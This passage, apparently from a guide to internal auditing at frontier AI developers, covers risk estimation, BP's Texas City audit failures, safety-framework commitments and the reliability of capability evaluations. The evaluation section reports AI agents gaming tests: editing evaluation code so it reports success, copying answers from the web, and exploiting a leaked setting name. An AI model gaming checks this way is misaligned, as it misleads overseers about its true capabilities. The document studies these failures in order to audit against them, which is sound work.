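The example developer's auditors could assume that four groups are capable of stealing the weights, that each tries once every two years, and that 0.5% of attempts succeed. That gives two attempts and a 1% chance of theft a year. If a security engineer thinks there are ten such groups, the auditors can change that assumption and recalculate the risk.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to make estimates for one of the nine attacks in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. When the researchers had language models play the part of experts, the models gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, and their estimates had less uncertainty. An auditor who uses a chatbot to fill in missing numbers may therefore get an estimate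 that is too low and understates the uncertainty.

In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. The auditors can use the method, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The numbers also describe harm from people misusing AI, so the auditors could not use them as estimates of the chance of weight theft.

Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), proposes reviewing a risk model when its predictions don't match actual harm, for example when it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly figures show no change. This works for common cyberattacks, but auditors could wait decades for enough cases of weight theft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says risk modelling for frontier AI is at an early stage. It says expert estimates may be necessary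 for rare, severe events, but researchers have barely explored how reliable these estimates are for frontier AI.

The company's own safety framework may not supply better numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one framework gave minimal detail on how the developer determines severity and probability, and recommended explicit estimates of both for each path to harm.

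All these methods start from a list of possible disasters, which may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes while a second, independent group estimates their likelihood and cost as an insurer would. Separating the two tasks makes sense for an audit unit too, since people who have invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its likelihood.

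### How BP's audits failed before Texas City

The chance that an audit gets a defect fixed depends on how likely the auditors are to find it and how likely managers are to repair it. Evidence on both comes from the oil industry.

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, James A. Baker III, then examined all five of BP's US refineries. It focused on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks rather than slips and falls.

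BP had been auditing process safety at each refinery at least every three years, as US workplace rules required. The audits typically lasted one working week, which the Panel thought was very little for a whole refinery. Nearly all the auditors were BP employees. They had at least ten years' experience, but BP gave them no formal training in auditing. They mainly checked whether the legally required systems existed, and BP apparently did not use the audits to find out whether those systems made the refineries safe. At two refineries, the Panel's consultants found problems that they believed BP's auditors had missed in an earlier audit.

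When auditors did find a problem, it often came back. In 2002 they found 62 pressure vessels and 650 relief valves overdue for inspection at BP's Carson refinery. Three years later they found 166 vessels and 134 valves overdue. Each refinery set its own deadlines and decided when a repair was complete, and nobody independent checked until the next audit. BP's chief executive, John Browne, later acknowledged "a stubbornness around getting things done".

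Executives heard little about the audits. For each site, BP's head of refining and marketing apparently learned only whether it complied with the rules or had problems to fix. The executive also sometimes received a short summary of findings during the year, or discussed audits with BP's internal audit group.

Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the federal Chemical Safety Board, said executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the audits and other risk information (Claims Journal, 2007).

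BP also judged its refineries by how often workers got hurt, and took improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. But most injuries come from falls and vehicle accidents, which have different causes from explosions. Records of more serious warnings were poor. From 2000 to 2005, Texas City reported only five incidents that could have become major accidents, but 14 that did. An auditor who estimated the chance of an explosion from those records would have been using bad data.

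Risk ranking also failed at Texas City. In 2003 the site assessed its 80 greatest major-accident risks and left out the processing unit involved in the explosion. It also left out the blowdown drums, which released flammable material into the open air, although an environmental assessment had ranked them second among the site's concerns. The two assessments defined harm differently, and apparently nobody compared them.

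The Baker Panel's findings are good evidence of how safety audits go wrong, because the Panel drew on site reviews, interviews and BP's own audit reports from several refineries. They don't prove that better audits would have prevented the explosion, because the Panel did not investigate the explosion's cause and had no comparable group of refineries with better audits.

BP responded by creating a separate audit group and planning to hire about half its auditors from outside. It planned ten days of fieldwork for each audit and independent checks on repairs. Such checks may improve the example developer's audits for little extra time. If its auditors have a 60% chance of finding a defect and managers have a 50% chance of repairing it properly, the chance of both is the 0.3 in the table. If 50 extra hours of checking raised the chance of a proper repair to 80%, the value of an audit hour would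 rise from $2,250 to about $3,390, even though the audit would take longer.

### Auditing a field with few settled methods

BP's auditors missed problems at refineries even though refineries had inspection schedules and engineering codes. Frontier AI has fewer settled standards, so an audit may find even less. If the chance that an audit gets a defect fixed were below 0.04 instead of 0.3, the unit would audit expenses first.

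The auditors could spend the first 100 of the 800 hours checking whether the company knows where every copy of its weights is and who approved each one. This check requires no new science. Even with only a 0.05 chance of getting the defect fixed, this short audit would be worth $3,000 an hour, more than the average for the full audit. Its results would also help the auditors decide whether to spend the other 700 hours.

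More audit hours may add very little where auditors cannot provide even limited assurance, as with a model's undiscovered dangerous abilities. The auditors should spend that time on controls they can test.

### Routine failures with large consequences

The auditors should rank each control by the worst losses it helps prevent, whatever department it belongs to. A control that looks routine can therefore rank high, even though expense fraud ranks low. The overdue valve inspection at Carson was a paperwork failure, but the valve was there to stop a vessel from bursting. At the example developer, an account that stays open after an employee leaves is an ordinary IT fault, but it could give a thief access to the weights.

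Budget decisions can have the same effect. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries after the company took over Texas City. Concern about cost discouraged officials there from replacing the blowdown drum with a safer flare system.

Ordinary business failures can also ruin a company without physically harming anyone. Suppose the example developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of publishing seriously false accounts, which would cost it $5 billion in lawsuits and lost funding, for an expected loss of $25 million a year. If the control meant to prevent this has a 0.2 chance of being defective, the audit has a 0.7 chance of getting it fixed, and the repair avoids $5 million of expected loss a year, a 600-hour audit is worth about $1,170 an hour. That is less than the value of auditing weight security but nearly four times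 the value of auditing expenses. The estimate should fall if outside accountants have already tested the same control, because a second audit is less likely to find anything new.

### How audit departments divide their time

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) asked 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025 how they expected to divide their audit plans over the next year. The largest differences came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting.

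| Share of the audit plan | Companies applying Sarbanes-Oxley | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reporting | 30% | 4% |
| Operations | 11% | 22% |
| Other legal compliance | 11% | 18% |
| Cybersecurity | 8% | 10% |
| Fraud | 4% | 6% |

If the example developer followed these averages after listing its shares, financial reporting would take the time of three of its ten auditors, instead of less than half the time of one. Unless it hired more people, it would have to take that time from other work. In the survey, 30% of audit heads said their funding was insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier.

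The figures describe plans, not hours worked, and only about 2% of respondents came from the information industry. The survey has no separate category for catastrophic harm to the public. Some work on such harm may be counted under operations or cybersecurity, so the figures can't show how much time auditors give it. Because they describe what other departments plan to do, the figures are a poor guide to what a frontier developer should do.

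Auditors also seem to favour subjects they know how to audit. In a 2026 briefing on North America, the IIA compared the risks that respondents ranked highest with the areas that got the most audit effort. The two matched closely for cybersecurity and regulatory change. Geopolitical uncertainty ranked 35 percentage points higher as a risk than as an audit priority, and participants in a discussion remarked that it is not a typical audit area. Some of this gap makes sense, because an auditor can do little about a war. Model evaluations are also unfamiliar to most auditors, but a developer's auditors could do more about them if they learned the skills.

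### Minimum coverage, separate budgets and legal duties

Because the estimates are uncertain, the example developer may not want to rely on value per hour alone. It could put legally required work first, since it cannot skip a compulsory test even if another audit has a higher value. But legal work tends to grow, and the finance department may want much more of it than the law requires. The auditors should reserve only the hours the law requires and rank any further legal work against all other audits. If the finance and safety executives both want the remaining hours, the chief audit executive must tell the board. PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit* lists such conflicting demands among the matters that the Standards now require auditors to report.

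Under a minimum coverage rule, the auditors examine every unit with the highest impact rating at least once in a fixed period, such as 18 months, however unlikely a failure seems. The rule doesn't depend on the yearly chance of disaster, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. It also stops managers from escaping an audit by describing their controls as strong. They might instead argue for a lower impact rating, so the board should approve the list of units with the highest rating.

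BP's refineries met a rule of this kind with a one-week audit every three years. A minimum for the example developer should therefore specify what the auditors must test, roughly how many hours they need, and who will check the fixes. Otherwise a short review of documents would satisfy it.

The board can also set separate budgets of hours for catastrophic and routine risks, with the auditors ranking units within each group. This keeps them from spending all the billing and payroll hours on one disaster with an exaggerated estimate, or all the weight security hours on a year of expense scandals. The split is partly arbitrary, but the auditors can check it by comparing the last audit that fits in one budget with the first one left out of the other. If the last catastrophic-risk audit is worth $1,500 an hour and the best routine audit left out is worth $300, the board has no reason to move hours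 to routine work.

The example developer can combine these rules by doing the legally required work, giving each unit that carries catastrophic risk a minimum audit, and ranking the remaining candidates by value per hour. Separate budgets become useful if the estimates keep changing widely between planning rounds. The auditors give the board the ranking, their estimates, and the values at which the order would change. A director who thinks weight theft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year can then see that expenses would rank higher on value per hour, and can ask the security staff why they disagree.

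## Turning safety framework commitments into audit criteria

One of the example developer's 24 units is compliance with its safety framework, and the auditors take most of their criteria for it from the framework itself. Companies write these frameworks for regulators, customers and staff at once, and mix firm promises with hopes and explanations. The auditors have to separate these before they can test compliance.

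### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, but the three companies differ in what they promise and how firmly.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

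Most of Anthropic's firm commitments now concern disclosure and procedure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and about once a year a third party must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are today. It has revised the policy four times since the rewrite. Among other changes, it redefined the point at which AI has automated AI research and allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

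OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that dates mostly from 2023.

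Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company commits to checking for these levels throughout a model's life and to planning its response in advance. Since version 3.0, published in September 2025, it has raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It has also added a section on governance, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. Thin governance rules make an audit harder because they don't make clear who was responsible for each decision.

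Because companies revise their safety frameworks so often, auditors need to record which version was in force when each decision was made. Judging an Anthropic release from March 2026 by the 2025 policy, for example, would mean testing commitments the company had already replaced.

### How the law makes these promises binding

Until California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a company that broke its safety framework risked mainly its reputation. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and bans materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies still choose most of their own thresholds and safeguards, and the law gives them a reason to word these vaguely, since it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise commitment.

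New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. At least once a year they must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With an illustrative $10 billion in annual revenue, the example developer could be fined up to $300 million. All three sets of rules also require companies to report serious incidents by a deadline, which calls for a separate audit.

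A developer's best-known framework may not be the one that carries the legal duty. In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says there that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic also deals with SB 53's definitions in separate documents. Auditors should extract the commitments from both kinds of document and mark those that carry a penalty if broken.

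Under these laws, an audit report that the company broke its framework may become evidence against it, and executives may press the auditors to soften the wording. The auditors should tell the general counsel about such a finding early, so that the company can correct any public statement it contradicts, but they should not change the facts in the report.

### Sorting promises into duties, intentions and descriptions

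The auditors start with the individual promises they identified in the framework when they checked the audit universe. Anthropic's clause on reporting noncompliance, for example, contains at least five: staff may report anonymously, they have more than one person to report to, the company investigates promptly, it updates the board every quarter, and it protects those who report. Of the example developer's 160 promises, 70 come from its framework (an illustrative figure).

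The auditors then sort each promise as a duty, an intention or a description, since each needs a different test.

| What the company wrote | Sort | What auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Duty | Whether it did so on time |
| Anthropic will work toward regular outside review of these reports | Intention | Whether it made a serious attempt |
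| OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers | Description | Whether the figure is true |

The verb in a commitment doesn't always show whether the commitment is binding. OpenAI "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying behaviour by a model, which is an intention. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This expectation is a duty in practice, and auditors can test it by comparing the times of alerts and pauses.

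An intention can also be specific. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty program, which pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success, so missing the goal would not have broken a promise. The company reported that it reached the goal on October 6, 2026, and an auditor could check the comparison behind that report.

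When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic's policy requires the company either to keep its practice consistent with that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. Auditors therefore need to read the Risk Reports as well as the policy.

### Owners, triggers and evidence

Each duty needs an owner. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, but many clauses name a team or nobody. Teams can change without anyone updating the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In such a case, auditors should ask who now does each task that the framework assigns to the team and look at that person's recent work.

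The trigger is the event that makes a duty apply. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published the next day. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. An auditor could find the time of that conclusion in internal records and check whether monitoring covered every such use from then on.

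The auditors also decide in advance what evidence would show that the company kept its commitment. For the Astra rule, they would need a list from the computing system of every time the model ran with tools, and a list from the monitoring system to compare it with. If they used only the monitoring system's list, they could not find a run that nobody monitored.

### Anthropic's lapses and the tolerance for error

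The tolerance is how far the company may depart from a criterion before the auditors report it. Anthropic promises a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis", and an auditor might allow up to 15 months between reviews. Without a limit set in advance, the auditors would have to decide whether a 17-month gap counts as approximately annual when they already knew the answer would embarrass someone.

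On the web page that records the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) includes a list from October 2024 of four ways in which it fell short during the policy's first year:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of model autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
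- In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, which was a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance. The disclosure is useful, but the company chose what to include and rated the severity itself.

An independent auditor might see larger differences between the four. A three-day delay rarely matters, but weak evaluations can make a dangerous model look safe, so auditors should be much less tolerant of the missing techniques and the missing safety margin.

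Anthropic dealt with its late evaluations partly by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that rushed tests were of lower quality. This is a sensible reason to change the rule, but the auditors should still record that the company missed the old deadline. Otherwise, management could remove any finding by relaxing the clause the company broke.

### Agreeing on the reading before the test

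Before they test a clause, the auditors write down how they read it and ask its owner to agree or object in writing, because after the test managers will know which reading favours them. If the auditors and the owner can't agree, the chief audit executive takes the question to the general counsel and, if necessary, the board.

OpenAI faced a dispute of this kind in February 2026, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that the release violated SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that the group read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.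 OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), and it believed this model lacked that autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

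The ambiguity was already apparent in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, which could conclude only that High cyber capability "probably" triggered these safeguards.

OpenAI's admission that the clause is ambiguous does not prove that it broke its framework. But because OpenAI published its interpretation together with the model, outsiders cannot tell whether staff had always understood the clause that way. An internal auditor could check whether earlier plans or minutes use the same interpretation. Even if the auditor accepted that interpretation, OpenAI would still need evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

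### One clause worked through

Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish risk analyses of some models that it uses only internally. The requirement applies if Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Suppose the example developer has copied this clause into its own framework. The clause has a weak point, which is that the 30 days begin when the company determines that the risk is higher. If nobody makes that determination, the deadline never arrives. The auditors raise this with the head of safety, who agrees that the risk committee should consider new test results within 10 days. They also agree that "significantly exceed" means at least one level higher on the company's internal risk scale. The audit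 file then contains this entry, in which all details are illustrative:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sort | Duty |
| Owner | Head of safety |
| Trigger | The committee records that a model is at least one risk level higher |
| Criteria | The committee considers test results within 10 days; the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of the trigger |
| Evidence | Models in the access system; dated test results; committee minutes; publication dates |
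| Tolerance | Up to three days late is a minor finding; anything more is a major one |

The auditors find nine internal models in the access system for January to June. They compare each model's test results with the risk scale and find that four reached a higher level. The company met both deadlines for two of them and took 33 days to publish the analysis of the third, which the auditors record as a minor finding.

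The committee did not discuss the fourth model until 47 days after the test results arrived. The company published its analysis 21 days later, within the framework's deadline, but by then researchers had used the model for 68 days. The auditors report a major finding against the 10-day criterion. They trace the delay to the committee's agenda, which includes test results only if the evaluation team asks. The head of safety agrees to have the system add new results to the agenda automatically.

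The example developer's framework contains 38 duties like this one (again an illustrative figure), too many to test in a single engagement. The auditors begin with the duties that, if breached, could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. They can check most publication dates in an afternoon, and should not let these easy tests take time from harder ones.

### Words such as "adequate"

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If auditors directly tested whether an assessment was adequate or safeguards were sufficient, they would be replacing the judgment of the people responsible with their own.

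Auditors can instead test how those people reached their judgment: whether they wrote down a standard before they saw the results, considered evidence against their conclusion, recorded any disagreement, and applied the same standard to the previous model.

Suppose the example developer decides that its safeguards are adequate if at most 2 in 1,000 expert attacks get through. In the test, 6 in 1,000 get through, and the committee approves the safeguards as "adequate in context". The auditors can report that the committee departed from its own standard without giving a reason, even if they don't know the right number. If the committee had never set a standard, the auditors would report that the control is poorly designed.

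### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

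Each of these conditions can become a criterion. The auditors would check who examined the rival's system, what evidence they had, and whether OpenAI announced the change. Dates matter most, because if product managers had planned the weaker safeguards before the rival's release, the rival was probably not the real reason for them.

If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, its policy requires it to delay further work as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A company could avoid this requirement by never looking for such evidence, so the auditors should check whether anyone has the job of assessing competitors, how often they do it, and who sees the results. The policy also requires Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk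 Report when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The auditors can check the minutes for these approvals.

### Frameworks amended shortly before a release

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which it was preparing to apply to a model for the first time. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the amended standard.

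Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level was many users getting around the model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be correct, but because of the timing, a model could comply with the new standard when it might not have complied with the old one, and a simple compliance test would not reveal this.

Auditors should judge the release against the version of the safety framework in force on the release date, and then against an earlier version, such as the one in force 90 days before. If the results differ, they should tell the board which clause changed, who proposed the change, and whether the reasons were recorded before anyone knew that the model would have trouble meeting the clause. The board may well accept the explanation, but it should hear it before the release if possible. A separate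 audit covers the approval of individual releases.

SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the justification for it, so the company could release a model before the public sees the change. But Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a list of the differences. An auditor can check both promises by comparing the publication date with the effective date, and the list with the old and new texts word by word.

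### Whether the framework is good enough

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are adequate for the risks. They propose that outsiders carry out compliance reviews. This could improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are cost, possible damage to the company's reputation, and the risk of leaking sensitive information. Using internal auditors lowers the risk of a leak, but the public will trust their conclusions less.

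There is a good case for having internal auditors review the framework's adequacy as well. A company can comply fully with a framework that requires very little, and an audit that checks only compliance would miss this. BP's refinery audits had the same weakness. The Standards already require auditors to judge whether their criteria are adequate, and there may be nobody else to review adequacy. Anthropic's yearly third-party review covers procedures and leaves out "substantive outcomes". A full outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research.

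The case against having internal auditors judge whether the policy is adequate is partly about skill. Specialists disagree about how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, and auditors have no accepted standard for settling the matter. A favourable opinion could give directors confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Auditors who helped set a threshold could also no longer audit it independently. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy, so auditors who called it inadequate would be criticising a decision by the people they report to.

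The objections to auditing the thresholds themselves are convincing, but auditors can still examine how the company decides that its framework is good enough. They can check whether each threshold has written reasons, whether someone other than its author challenged those reasons, and whether the company reconsidered them after an incident. To assess the thresholds, the auditors can hire outside specialists and pass the specialists' opinion to the board unchanged.

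Auditors can draw on published grading rubrics, such as the one Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024, which grades frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, including credibility, robustness and external scrutiny. Outsiders usually have only the published text, so they may give a well-written framework a better grade than the company's practice deserves. Internal auditors can apply the same criteria to internal records. At the example developer, they might find that 5 of the framework's 12 thresholds (illustrative figures) have no written reasons. They could report this as a finding without knowing where the thresholds should be.

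## Auditing the reliability of model evaluations

A company decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold mainly by running evaluations. If an evaluation is faulty, the company can follow every later rule and still release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

The example developer tests each major model on 100 tasks that involve breaking into computer systems. A model that can complete 20% of them needs stronger safeguards. The newest model completed 15, and the evaluation team told the release committee that it was "below the threshold". The auditors want to know whether the records support that claim. The developer's figures are again illustrative.

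### From a threat to a test plan

An evaluation starts with a threat, such as a criminal with little training who uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The team identifies the abilities that would make the threat realistic and designs tasks that require them. These tasks unavoidably substitute for the real attack to some extent, and they may be easier than it or cover only part of it. For example, in one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model predicts how mutations affect a well-studied human protein, as a stand-in for skills that could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. OpenAI found it difficult to set a threshold for this test, and chose one after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

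Auditors can check whether the team wrote down its reasons for using a protein as a stand-in for a pathogen, consulted people who know the field, and recorded which threats it decided not to test for, though they can't judge whether the stand-in is a good one. They also ask for a test plan dated before the first run. The plan should name the tasks, the model version, the computing limit, the grading method, the rules for discarding a run, and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. Without a plan, a team that dislikes a result can change any of these and believe it is correcting a mistake.

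The tasks should also be new to the model, because otherwise a high score may reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in browser software. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Auditors can ask for the same comparison between old and new tasks, and search the training data for the text of the test.

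The test environment can leak answers too. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked models to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, without telling them that only one of the five candidates did. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". Astra scored zero anyway, but the leak was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

### Which model took the test

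Outside testers need time before a release, so they often receive an unfinished model. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Testing an unfinished model is usually reasonable, but further training can make the results out of date. A company can compute a fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The auditors compare the fingerprint in the evaluation log with that of the released model. If the fingerprints differ, the auditors ask what changed and who decided that the results still applied.

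Sometimes the model that answers an evaluation's questions isn't the one being evaluated. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a safety filter in Anthropic's own apps flagged a prompt meant for Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Developers can also mislabel results when they publish them. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures that named Mythos instead of Fable and a score that gave the wrong effort setting.

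### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, for example with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing power. A determined attacker would make this effort, so a test without it will understate the danger. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits details of the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

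The clearest evidence concerns how much computing a model may use. Models read and write text in tokens, roughly pieces of words, and testers usually limit the number a model may use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this limit in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the testing firm Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

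A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, covered more fields. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million increased scores on software tasks by about 25%. AISI also estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

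More compute doesn't always raise a model's score. On a health test, every model AISI examined stopped improving within its usual compute limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget brought one model almost no gain on the Cybench cyber tasks. Auditors should therefore ask for scores at several compute limits. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

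At the example developer, 11 of the 85 failed runs stopped because they reached the limit of 2 million tokens. The auditors ask the team to continue those runs from where they stopped, up to 10 million tokens, and the model completes four of them. Its score is 15 at the lower limit and 19 at the higher one. Restarting the 11 runs from the beginning would have been unfair because it would have given the model a second attempt at those tasks but not at the others it failed.

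Refusals can hide ability as well. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create biological threats. The model scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. For its most serious biological threshold, OpenAI also tested a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse. The auditors check that the team decided how to count refusals before it saw the scores. For more detailed criteria, they can start from AISI's July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments.

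### Missing runs, logs and graders

The auditors next count the runs. The example developer's computing system shows that the team started 103 runs for the 100 tasks. Three crashed before the model had done anything, and the test plan allowed the team to repeat them, so there is no finding. Running the whole test twice and reporting only one score would be a serious finding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns researchers against picking the best run after seeing the results. In a safety evaluation, the team may instead be tempted to pick the run in which the model performed worst.

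A score doesn't show how the model got it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects cases in which the logs showed that scores were misleading. Some agents found the answers to cyber challenges on blogs, and others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. In other cases, conflicting instructions or pop-up windows hindered agents that might otherwise have succeeded.

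Graders make mistakes, whether they are people, programs or other AI models. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser software. OpenAI discovered that the test's public grader could not accurately tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added a second AI agent to check each solution. Because that agent may also be wrong, auditors should have people grade a sample of the same solutions, including ones the grader rejected.

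The example developer's auditors hire a specialist to read all 100 logs. The grader rejected two correct solutions. It also accepted two that the model had copied from the internet, which the test plan counts as failures. The errors cancel out, so the score stays at 15, but the auditors report both kinds of error because they may not cancel out next time.

### What 15 out of 100 shows

A score on 100 tasks is an estimate of how often the model would succeed on tasks of that kind. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far chance could have moved it. The 95% interval contains every true success rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

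|0.15 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 100)

The left side is the gap between the score and the true rate. The right side is the largest gap that chance would normally produce, meaning that about 95% of scores would fall within it. For a true rate of 20%, the gap is 0.05, which is smaller than the right side, 0.078, so 20% is in the interval. Solving for both ends gives an interval of about 9% to 23%.

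The result therefore doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would complete 15 or fewer of 100 tasks about 13% of the time. The whole interval would fall below 20% if the model completed no more than 12 of the 100 tasks, or if the team used about 250 tasks and the model still completed 15% of them. At the higher token limit, where the model completed 19 tasks, the interval is about 13% to 28%.

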